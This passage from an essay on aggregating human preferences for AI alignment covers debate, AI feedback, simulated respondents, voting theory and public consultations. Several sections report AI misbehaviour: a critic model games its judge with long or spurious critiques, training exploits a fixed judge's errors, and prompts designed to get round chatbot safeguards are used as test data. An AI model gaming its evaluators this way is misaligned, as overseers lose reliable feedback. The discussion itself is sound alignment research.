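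The critic could also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every case, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for explanation. Kenton and colleagues note that in a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found a critic winning with spurious objections. A critic therefore needs its own restrictions, and someone has to identify them.

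### Debates

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had been right, about half of them switched to it.

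In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known technologies and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Both studies also tested AI judges, and Carro and colleagues' results varied widely.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
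| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, technology claims (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, technology claims | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, technology claims | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, technology claims | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The title of the second study slightly overstates the result for people. The study's percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. With groups this small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the debate group's 57.6% is not reliably better than tossing a coin. The debate group's improvement is better supported, although that group started lower and so had more room to improve. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 judgements for each method, so their result is stronger evidence that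 debate helps people.

Debate may be more useful when the debaters know something the judge does not. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The installation log is a similar case, because an opposing system with the full record could point out the hidden error.

Every question in these studies had a correct answer. In a debate about two hospital plans, one side could expose a false forecast in the same way. But if both sides agree on the forecasts and disagree about how many years of waiting justify preventing one death, there may be no false claim to expose. The more persuasive side could then win for reasons unrelated to the judge's values.

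### Replacing the respondent

Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons instead of people, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles and a model chooses the answer that fits them better. The model can judge millions of pairs without fatigue, but a fixed judge has errors that training can exploit, as the mathematics experiment showed.

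Written principles also leave much undecided. A hospital could write "save as many lives as possible" and "share deaths fairly between districts", but the model would have to decide how to weigh one against the other. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested models on cases where the principles in developers' published specifications conflict. They found contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, and strong disagreement between models predicted these problems well. A hospital could therefore have several models apply its principles, then ask people about the cases on which the models disagree.

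Another option is to have a model imitate particular people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. Because people don't always give the same answers twice, the researchers measured the model's accuracy against each person's own consistency. The model predicted people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as they repeated them two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80% of her answers, that would mean correctly predicting 68% of all her answers.

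The model's accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups when it received interviews than when it received only a demographic description. A model with high average accuracy can still be wrong often about a small group. If it matches only 50% of the answers from a group that makes up 5% of the population, but 90% of everyone else's, its overall accuracy is 88%. On queries with two options, 50% is no better than a coin toss. If the group is the residents of the hospital's poorer district, the simulated survey would replace their preferences with noise or with other people's preferences.

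Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographic profiles and beliefs of human participants. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants. The higher accuracy is an advantage for checking facts, but it also means the judges failed to imitate the participants, because an accurate imitation would have included their mistakes.

Describing someone's values to a model may not be enough either. Mahajan and colleagues gave models a ranking of 16 values based on the models' own earlier answers, then asked them to choose between actions in moral dilemmas. Giving them the ranking often made their choices less consistent with it. Describing a respondent's priorities to a model might work no better, but this would need to be tested.

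### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked what language models themselves prefer, then used simulated citizens to change those preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid causing global devastation. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and required them to choose A or B, repeating each pair in the opposite order. A program chose further pairs that had close estimated utilities or that it had rarely compared. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own amount of noise.

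The larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

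Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they inferred this number from a curve relating utility to the number of lives, which can turn a small difference in utility into a large exchange rate. If multiplying the number of lives by ten raises utility by only half a point, a half-point gap between two countries becomes a ratio of ten to one. The result is evidence of bias, but the size of the ratio partly reflects how little the model's choices depended on the number of lives.

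Mazeika and colleagues proposed retraining models towards the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss an issue before voting. They simulated one as follows:

1. For each of 15,932 queries, a program drew ten profiles from US census data, including age, occupation and income.
2. One language model, Llama-3.3-70B, played all ten citizens. The discussion had two turns, and a randomly chosen citizen spoke in each.
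3. Every simulated citizen wrote out some reasoning and voted for one of the two outcomes.
4. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the votes, while limiting changes to the model's other behaviour.

The smaller model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 41.7% to 79.6% on queries held back from training. The 15,932 queries used only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 85 queries on average. Most of the held-back queries therefore probably paired outcomes that had also appeared in training, which makes the test easier.

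A bigger weakness is that no real citizens took part. The score measures how well one model learned to copy another's votes, not whether either could predict what people would decide after a discussion. At most two of the ten simulated citizens spoke about each query, so there was also little discussion to learn from. (Whether even an accurate simulation would have any authority is a separate question.)

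The method's dependence on forced choices raises a further doubt. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o barely changed when they translated the queries, reworded them or relabelled the options. But none of these checks allowed a third answer. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and the models did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons.

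The extra options also changed how well a model's ranking of values matched its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship) was about 0.2 when the model had to choose both between abstract values and in the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When neutral answers were allowed in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers, which in that last case left few choices for ranking the values. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect a lack of data.

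This experiment weakens the claim in *Utility Engineering* that larger models' preferences are more complete. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model chose between A and B, but a model can choose decisively when forced to, even if it would have declined given the option. The experiment does not refute the paper's finding that larger models' choices form few cycles, because it used different queries.

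### How to check a substitute

Testing any of these substitutes requires a trusted answer. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because a program could check the answers, and they point out that developers who had such answers for other tasks would simply train on them. Researchers can compare simulated respondents with real ones, but only on questions that people can answer well.

Suppose the hospital trains a model to imitate its raters, and it matches 95% of their answers to ordinary queries. When comparing the installation logs, a perfect imitation would prefer the one that hides the failure, as the rater did. If the model instead preferred the log that shows the error, it might have correctly inferred what happened or made a mistake. Either way, its answer would be marked wrong because it differed from the rater's.

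Researchers can run a wider range of tests by giving non-experts AI help with questions that experts can answer, then checking whether the non-experts reach the same conclusions as the experts. Kenton and colleagues describe this approach, known as sandwiching. The hospital could similarly give raters and their AI assistants the forecasts for two plans that other hospitals adopted ten years ago, then compare their verdicts with those of people who know how both plans turned out. If the verdicts matched, the hospital would have reason to trust the assistants with similar plans, but less reason to trust them with an unusual plan that a system had found by searching for high predicted rewards.

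Such a test mainly checks whether raters understood what would happen, because after ten years the hospital can count the deaths but still can't measure how much they matter. To check how a model weighs deaths against years of waiting, the hospital can only compare the model's choices with those of people who have seen the relevant facts and had time to consider them.

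## Combining the comparisons of many people

Even well-informed people who have had time to think will disagree about how many years of waiting are worth accepting to prevent a death. A hospital that can adopt only one plan must combine their answers into one ranking, as must a developer who trains one reward model on many raters' answers. The usual method is to fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, which treats disagreement between people as if one person were answering inconsistently. Using this method amounts to choosing a voting rule, and other voting rules can produce a different winner from the same answers.

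Suppose 100 people compare plans A, B and C, and answer without error. Sixty of them rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40 rank B first, C second and A third.

| Plan | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40. But if the hospital asks about all pairs equally often, the fitted model ranks B first, 0.31 points above A, and predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, when only 40% did.

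The result depends on which outcomes the hospital asks people to compare, and how often. If it removes C from the list, A wins, even though nobody ranked C first or changed their mind about A and B. A also wins with C on the list if the hospital asks about A and B more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs.

Someone looking for a compromise might well prefer B, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. But a hospital that simply fits the standard model has adopted this view of compromise without discussing it.

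### The Borda count

The fit puts B first because Bradley–Terry scores rank options by total wins when people compare all pairs equally often. With unlimited answers, a fit that can give each option any score is therefore equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

"Hidden context" is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering. For example, suppose a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from richer families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If 80% of students lose one unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten, mentioning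 them raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of the answers favor leaving them out.

The fit ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If 21 of the 60 people who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 0.595 and A comes first. Patients whose treatment depends on the result might do this, though paid raters may have little interest in doing so.

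### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). His theorem applies to a finite group of at least two people and a list of at least three options. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings into one collective ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

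- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference whatever others prefer.

The Borda count violates the condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how each person ranks those two. When 21 people moved C above B, A overtook B, although nobody had changed how they ranked A and B. Majority voting on each pair meets this condition, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

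That condition can be relaxed when strength of preference is known. Arrow's version requires counting a person who slightly prefers A to B the same as one who strongly prefers A. If the hospital knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, the collective order of two plans could depend on people's utilities for those two plans. Ranking plans by average utility meets this weaker condition and the other three.

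In the example, the strength of people's preferences can reverse the result even when all 100 rankings stay the same. If the 60 people value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the 40 value B at 1 and A at 0, B has the higher average, 0.94 against 0.60. If the 60 instead value B at 0.1 and the 40 value A at 0.8, A has the higher average, 0.92 against 0.46.

The scale for strength of preference has to be common to everyone. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that the impossibility remains if each person's strength of preference is known only on their own scale. Queries about gambles measure each person's utilities on a separate scale, so they don't solve the problem.

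### When the fit overrules everyone

Real reward models calculate scores from a description of each option, which causes a further problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test such models against two requirements in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires a model to rank one option above another whenever everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires a model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. The example with A, B and C already violates majority consistency, because the majorities support the order A, B, C but the fit returns B, A, C.

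A Bradley–Terry fit that can give any option any score at least respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that this is no longer guaranteed when the score is a weighted sum of facts about the option. The example below adapts a construction from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Three people compare national transplant plans. Two care only about deaths, and one only about the longest wait.

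| Plan | Deaths prevented | Change in the longest wait | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 0 | None | 0 |
| Small improvement | 1 | 1 day shorter | −0.004 |
| Large plan | 400 | 500 days longer | 0.54 |
| Larger plan | 500 | 700 days longer | 0.86 |

All three people prefer the small improvement to the current rules, but the fit gives the improvement a lower score. The fit subtracts points for each death prevented and adds points for each extra day of waiting. The two large plans dominate the comparisons, and in those plans saving more lives comes with longer waits. Several combinations of weights reproduce the answers about the large plans fairly well, and the best-fitting combination has both signs wrong.

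The example is contrived, and the difference in scores is tiny. Hollender and Kraiczy also acknowledge that a large group of raters will seldom agree unanimously. They think the problem matters more when a few written principles replace people, because an answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. They prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. For weighted sums, they could guarantee unanimity in an idealised case where comparisons are spread evenly over all possible trade-offs, but majority consistency could still fail.

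Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option that beats the most rivals by majority, among those that some set of weights could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This works if each person's own ranking follows from some set of weights. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and let each option's score deviate from the weighted sum. The deviations cannot carry over to new options, so a developer can use only the weights. On one set of real preferences, these weights violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than an ordinary fit. That is a modest improvement. (They also found an error in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which they say is correctable.)

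### How much welfare a vote can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of not knowing how strongly people feel. They divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a method chooses, and call the worst possible ratio the method's distortion. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person answers by their own Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies the difference between two utilities by a number β. A larger β means fewer errors. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

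(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

To see why, suppose one of many plans is special. About 20% of people value the special plan at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value the special plan at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With β at 5, when the special plan is compared with another, members of the minority choose the special plan 99% of the time, and members of the majority choose the other plan 62% of the time. As a result, every comparison splits evenly. The special plan has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but even with a million answers a hospital could only guess which plan is special. The hospital cannot tell that the minority's preference is ten times as strong, because the rate at which people choose a plan cannot exceed 100%.

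Nash learning, which trains a system through a game between two policies, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. The distortion of the standard method is at least about β when β is large. It can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far the system may move from its starting policy, as they usually do. These results describe the worst case rather than what typically happens.

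Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same facts and that the researcher can ask about any trade-off. One comparison per person is then enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This is consistent with the result on distortion because the model also gives everyone's set of weights the same overall size, and so assumes a common scale that comparisons alone cannot provide.

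Even under these assumptions, one answer per person cannot show how widely utilities vary. Suppose half the people asked about A and B prefer A, and half of a different group prefer C to D. The hospital can't tell whether choosing A and C would disappoint the same half of the population twice or each half once. Two comparisons per person, or one that also asks whether the preference is strong, would reveal the whole distribution of preferences. The hospital could then choose a plan with slightly lower average utility that leaves fewer people badly off. Many datasets do not record who gave which answer, so developers who use them cannot learn this distribution even if each rater answered hundreds of queries.

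### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to have a machine make decisions based on many people's comparisons used the Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars that gave people no option to treat lives equally. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) showed each visitor to a website 13 crashes that would kill someone whether the car stayed on course or swerved. The crashes varied in how many people or pets would die, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They also varied in the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status. The survey treated every victim's identity and fate as certain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the researchers acknowledged this limitation.

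The website collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports 2.3 million participants. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 responses and found three clusters. The western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the southern one covers Latin America and countries with French influence. MIT News reports that people in southern countries tended more strongly to favour the young than people in eastern ones. In countries with more economic inequality, people also favoured high-status victims more strongly. A single worldwide average therefore depends on how many people from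 each country visited the website.

The visitors also chose to take part. Many were men, graduates and people in their twenties or thirties, and people without internet access could not answer. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias caused by who takes part. According to MIT News, the researchers found no marked differences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion among the 491,921 people who gave such details. This reduces the concern about those characteristics, but it does not show what people who never visited the website would have chosen.

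Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from about 1.3 million of these people to build a system that decides new dilemmas in four steps:

1. Collect each person's comparisons.
2. Fit a version of Thurstone's model to each person's answers, with a weight for each fact about the crash.
3. Average the weights across all the people.
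4. In a new dilemma, choose the option with the highest score under the average weights.

They prove that under this averaged model, a broad class of voting rules, including the Borda count, would choose the same option. This agreement seems to avoid the conflict between A and B, but averaging has already replaced the people who disagree with one typical voter and random noise around her. Unless the researchers rescale the fitted weights, averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their weights are larger.

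*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how averaging people's weights affects minorities. Suppose 70% of people want to allocate kidneys only by the years of life gained, and 30% only by time waited. The average weights are then 0.7 and 0.3. If the differences between patients on these two facts are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority gets its way in 26% of the cases on which the groups disagree. This is less than the minority's share of the population, and it shrinks as the groups' views become more opposed. If everyone answers honestly, averaging is still better for the minority than a majority vote on each case, which the minority would always lose. If both groups exaggerate their views strategically, the majority wins every dispute whenever the result is stable.

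*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using a descriptive experiment to guide automated decisions. Awad had described the experiment as purely descriptive, yet he and two other team members also helped propose automating decisions with its data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out the victims' race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice. It is surely the right choice, but the researchers had to make it themselves, and they could have left out social status too.

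### Who loses under each repair

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid replacing a divided population with one typical person. The table applies them to the 60 people who rank A, B, C and the 40 who rank B, C, A.

| Method | Result | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry fit | B | The 60, who get their second choice |
| A range of scores for each plan, judged by its low end | B | The same 60 people |
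| Several reward models, one picked at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Anyone whose ranking the chosen model does not share |
| More weight for some groups in one fit | B, unless A's supporters have over two-thirds of the weight | Groups whose weight is cut |
| A separate result for each group | A for the 60, B for the 40 | People whose group nobody has identified |
| Majority rule | A | The 40, who get their last choice |

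Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the training data did not show which standard they had used for each pair. The researchers then tested the models on pairs containing a safe answer and a harmful one, written in response to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did so in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers used the average of the range, and in 13.4% when they used its low end. With the low end, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

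The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed answers. Caution makes sense when one side fears serious harm, but it also gives a small group something close to a veto, even if most people would benefit greatly from what the group dislikes.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward models so that, for each pair of options, the share of models that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In the example, three models that rank A, B, C and two that rank B, C, A would match every comparison exactly. The method does not require knowing who gave which answer. But like Nash learning, it suits a chatbot better than a hospital, which would still have to pick one of the models.

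Reweighting can correct a skewed sample, for example by giving more weight to older people in the Moral Machine data, but it still produces one result for everybody. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead train one policy that responds differently to members of different groups, which may overlap. Their method gives every named group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 8% better than what their method served, and 28% better than what Nash learning served. The method needs more answers as the smallest group gets smaller, and it offers no guarantee to a minority within a group.

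Under majority rule, C doesn't affect the choice between A and B, but 40 people get their last choice. Nash learning also picks A here, because A beats both B and C. When majority preferences form a cycle, it picks at random from a mixture of options, and people may not judge a mixture by how often its parts win. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) give the example of a comfortable driving policy that 60% of people prefer to a fast one. A policy that mixes the two equally could be more popular than either, because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed. They ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately. In their driving study, people preferred the mixture chosen this way to the one based on overall comparisons. But the researcher has to decide how well a policy must do on each criterion, so people who care most about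 a criterion with a low requirement may lose out.

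## Whether comparisons can settle how society should be organised

A patient who loses out under a hospital's plan can usually appeal to a ministry or a court, because laws limit what the hospital may do. Could comparisons also settle what those laws should be, and how a society should arrange its taxes, courts and elections? The case for saying yes builds on Russell's complete futures:

1. A complete future includes everything that happens in a society, including how the government treats people and how they feel about it.
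2. Institutions matter to people only because of what happens under them.
3. Someone who could rank the futures to which two sets of institutions might lead would therefore have considered everything about them that matters to her.
4. So the best institutions are the ones whose futures people, taken together, most prefer.

The argument doesn't assume that markets, equality or democracy are good. Anyone who rejects its conclusion seems forced to defend institutions that give people a future they like less. The argument also separates two kinds of political disagreement. Opponents in a debate about a wealth tax may disagree about what the tax would do or about which future they want.

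Three projects have used people's choices to design rules for sharing money, distributing food and guiding a chatbot, but nobody has tried this for a whole society.

### Voting on how to share money

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had people play an investment game in groups of four. In every round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received an equal amount, which was ten in some groups and less in others. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution scheme paid it back to the players.

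The researchers started with three traditional schemes. The strict egalitarian scheme divides the fund equally. The libertarian scheme pays each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The liberal egalitarian scheme pays people according to the share of their own coins they contributed, so giving two coins out of two earns more than giving five out of ten. The table shows the payouts if a rich player contributes five of her ten coins and three poor players each contribute both of theirs.

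| Scheme | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poor player | Rich player's total, including the coins she kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

If the rich player contributed nothing, she would end the round with 12.4 coins under the strict egalitarian scheme and 10 under the liberal egalitarian one. Both schemes therefore give her a reason to stop contributing, which would shrink the fund for everyone.

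To find a more popular scheme, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate players from about 4,000 earlier sessions. They then used reinforcement learning to design a scheme that would win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible. The researchers tested this scheme on new people and used the data to improve the simulated players. The final scheme resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins.

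In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the learned scheme and ten under a traditional one, then voted for the one they preferred. The learned scheme won about 66% of votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 61% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal groups it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which is not reliably different from a tie. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people for about an hour to act as referees who redistributed the money, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the learned scheme to the human referees.

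The players had some authority, because their votes set the chance that each scheme would be used for four more rounds. A scheme chosen by three of the four players had a 75% chance. The researchers decided everything else, including the rules of the game and the goal of winning votes. They say their results do not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should decide which policies to carry out.

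A majority vote in this game is weak evidence that a scheme is just. In pilot tests, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much they had received relative to their endowment, so people may mostly have voted for the scheme that paid them well. Voting after ten rounds also favours schemes that do well quickly. *Deep mechanism design*, a later paper on the same game, reports that when all players had equal endowments, the system overpaid people for contributing, presumably to teach them sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

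### Rules for donated food

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it spare food, its staff choose which charity gets each donation, and volunteers deliver it. A fifth of the charities were receiving 70% of the donations, often because staff chose whatever was convenient.

Over a year, 23 participants helped to design a new rule. They were 412 Food Rescue staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the charities. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of made-up charities, described by features such as the driving time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a version of Thurstone's model to each person's answers. Fifteen participants stayed for all the individual sessions. They also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whether those rules or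 the fitted models should represent them. Ten chose the fitted model.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the available charities, and the Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who discussed voting power thought it should depend on people's roles. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The three staff members who took part therefore had almost half the votes between them.

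Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations to compare the new rule with the staff's actual decisions. They measured inequality between charities with the Gini index, which is 0 if all charities receive the same number of donations and 100 if one charity receives everything. Under the new rule, the index fell from 68 to 42, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are promising, but a replay cannot show whether each charity would have accepted the food or whether a volunteer would have driven it.

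The rule shows a staff member the 12 highest-ranked charities, and she makes the final choice. Almost all the participants wanted it this way, because staff may know things that are not in the model's data, such as which charity would make pies from a load of peaches.

### Public input on a chatbot's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, equivalent to six pairwise comparisons, and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

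The participants were not asked to read the Model Spec, so the 80% does not measure their approval of it. OpenAI also points out that the model had already learned from human preferences. It may therefore have agreed with people on points that the document leaves open.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the project by the consulting company OwnYourAI, many participants wanted the models to write more tailored political content, and many wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the political content change because of the risk of mass political targeting, and postponed the erotica change until it had better safeguards.

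OpenAI may have been right about political content. A participant who sees one tailored message can reasonably find it harmless, but she cannot see the effect of a campaign sending a million of them. The same difficulty arises with any priority that concerns a whole rule. Still, the people consulted had no vote on the outcome, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can suggest changes and that staff from several departments approve the final text.

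All three projects dealt with narrow questions. Whether the method could settle a society's basic institutions, even with better data and forecasts, depends on the answers to six objections. Philosophers and economists raised most of these long before reward models existed.

### How an outcome came about

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that nobody can tell whether a distribution of wealth is just without knowing its history. Applied to comparisons, his argument goes as follows:

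1. Two societies can have exactly the same distribution of wealth, although people in one acquired it through work, trade and gifts, and people in the other through theft.
2. The society built on trade and gifts is just, and the one built on theft is unjust.
3. A comparison of outcomes shows only who ends up with what.
4. So comparisons of outcomes cannot settle which society is just.

Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million fans each pay 25 cents to watch him, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. If the original distribution was fair and everyone paid willingly, Nozick saw no reason to call the new one unfair. Survey respondents shown only the two distributions might well favour the more equal one.

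A defender of comparisons can include the history in the description of each outcome. Respondents would then choose between a society that is unequal because people bought tickets and one that is equal because the government took the money back. The description would also have to cover the past, since a description of a complete future starts today and the theft may have happened a century ago. Neither change is difficult in principle, and together they deal with the third step.

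But Nozick also regarded rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as one kind of benefit among others. If a utility function subtracts points for every theft, maximising it would mean committing one theft to prevent two, however large the penalty, because the same penalty applies to the thefts prevented. And if most respondents preferred the history with the theft, perhaps because their own families had gained from it, Nozick would still call the result unjust. Adding the history therefore satisfies people who think theft makes a society worse, but not those who think theft is wrong however many people prefer the result.

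### Preferences shaped by deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to describe people who adjust their preferences to what they can get. Amartya Sen gave an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally more deprived.

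The survey asked people about their health and not about how to organise society, but a similar effect would undermine comparisons of institutions:

1. People who have long gone without something often stop wanting it or complaining about its absence.
2. Comparisons count what people want now.
3. So comparisons can favour the very institutions that deprived people.

Suppose 70% of women who grew up without schooling prefer a society in which girls stay at home, and 70% of women who went to school prefer one in which girls are educated. In a survey, most women would then favour whichever system their country already had, and surveying more women would only make that result more precise.

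The usual reply is to count informed preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they knew the alternatives and had time to think. Hospitals already do something like this when they describe life on dialysis before asking about waiting times. But someone has to decide which preferences need correcting and what counts as informed. A government that wants to close religious schools could claim parents would agree if they understood the benefits of secular ones.

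Elster's work suggests a test that relies less on experts and more on a person's own later choices. If someone moves to a city, comes to like it, and still prefers it after moving back to the countryside, she has probably learned something about cities. If she goes back to preferring the countryside, she was probably adapting to wherever she lived. The test could work for schooling, because many women have lived both with and without it, but it can't work for whole societies, because nobody has grown up under two constitutions. The problem Wei Dai raised about simulated lives also applies, since a person who had grown up elsewhere might not have the same values.

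### Preference and consent

A surgeon who can predict with 99% accuracy that a patient would choose an operation still has to ask him. The prediction may be excellent evidence of what he prefers, but it does not give her permission. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls held that a government needs something similar before it uses its power over citizens, namely a constitution whose essentials they could all reasonably be expected to endorse. An argument against relying on comparisons follows:

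1. Laws bind people who opposed them.
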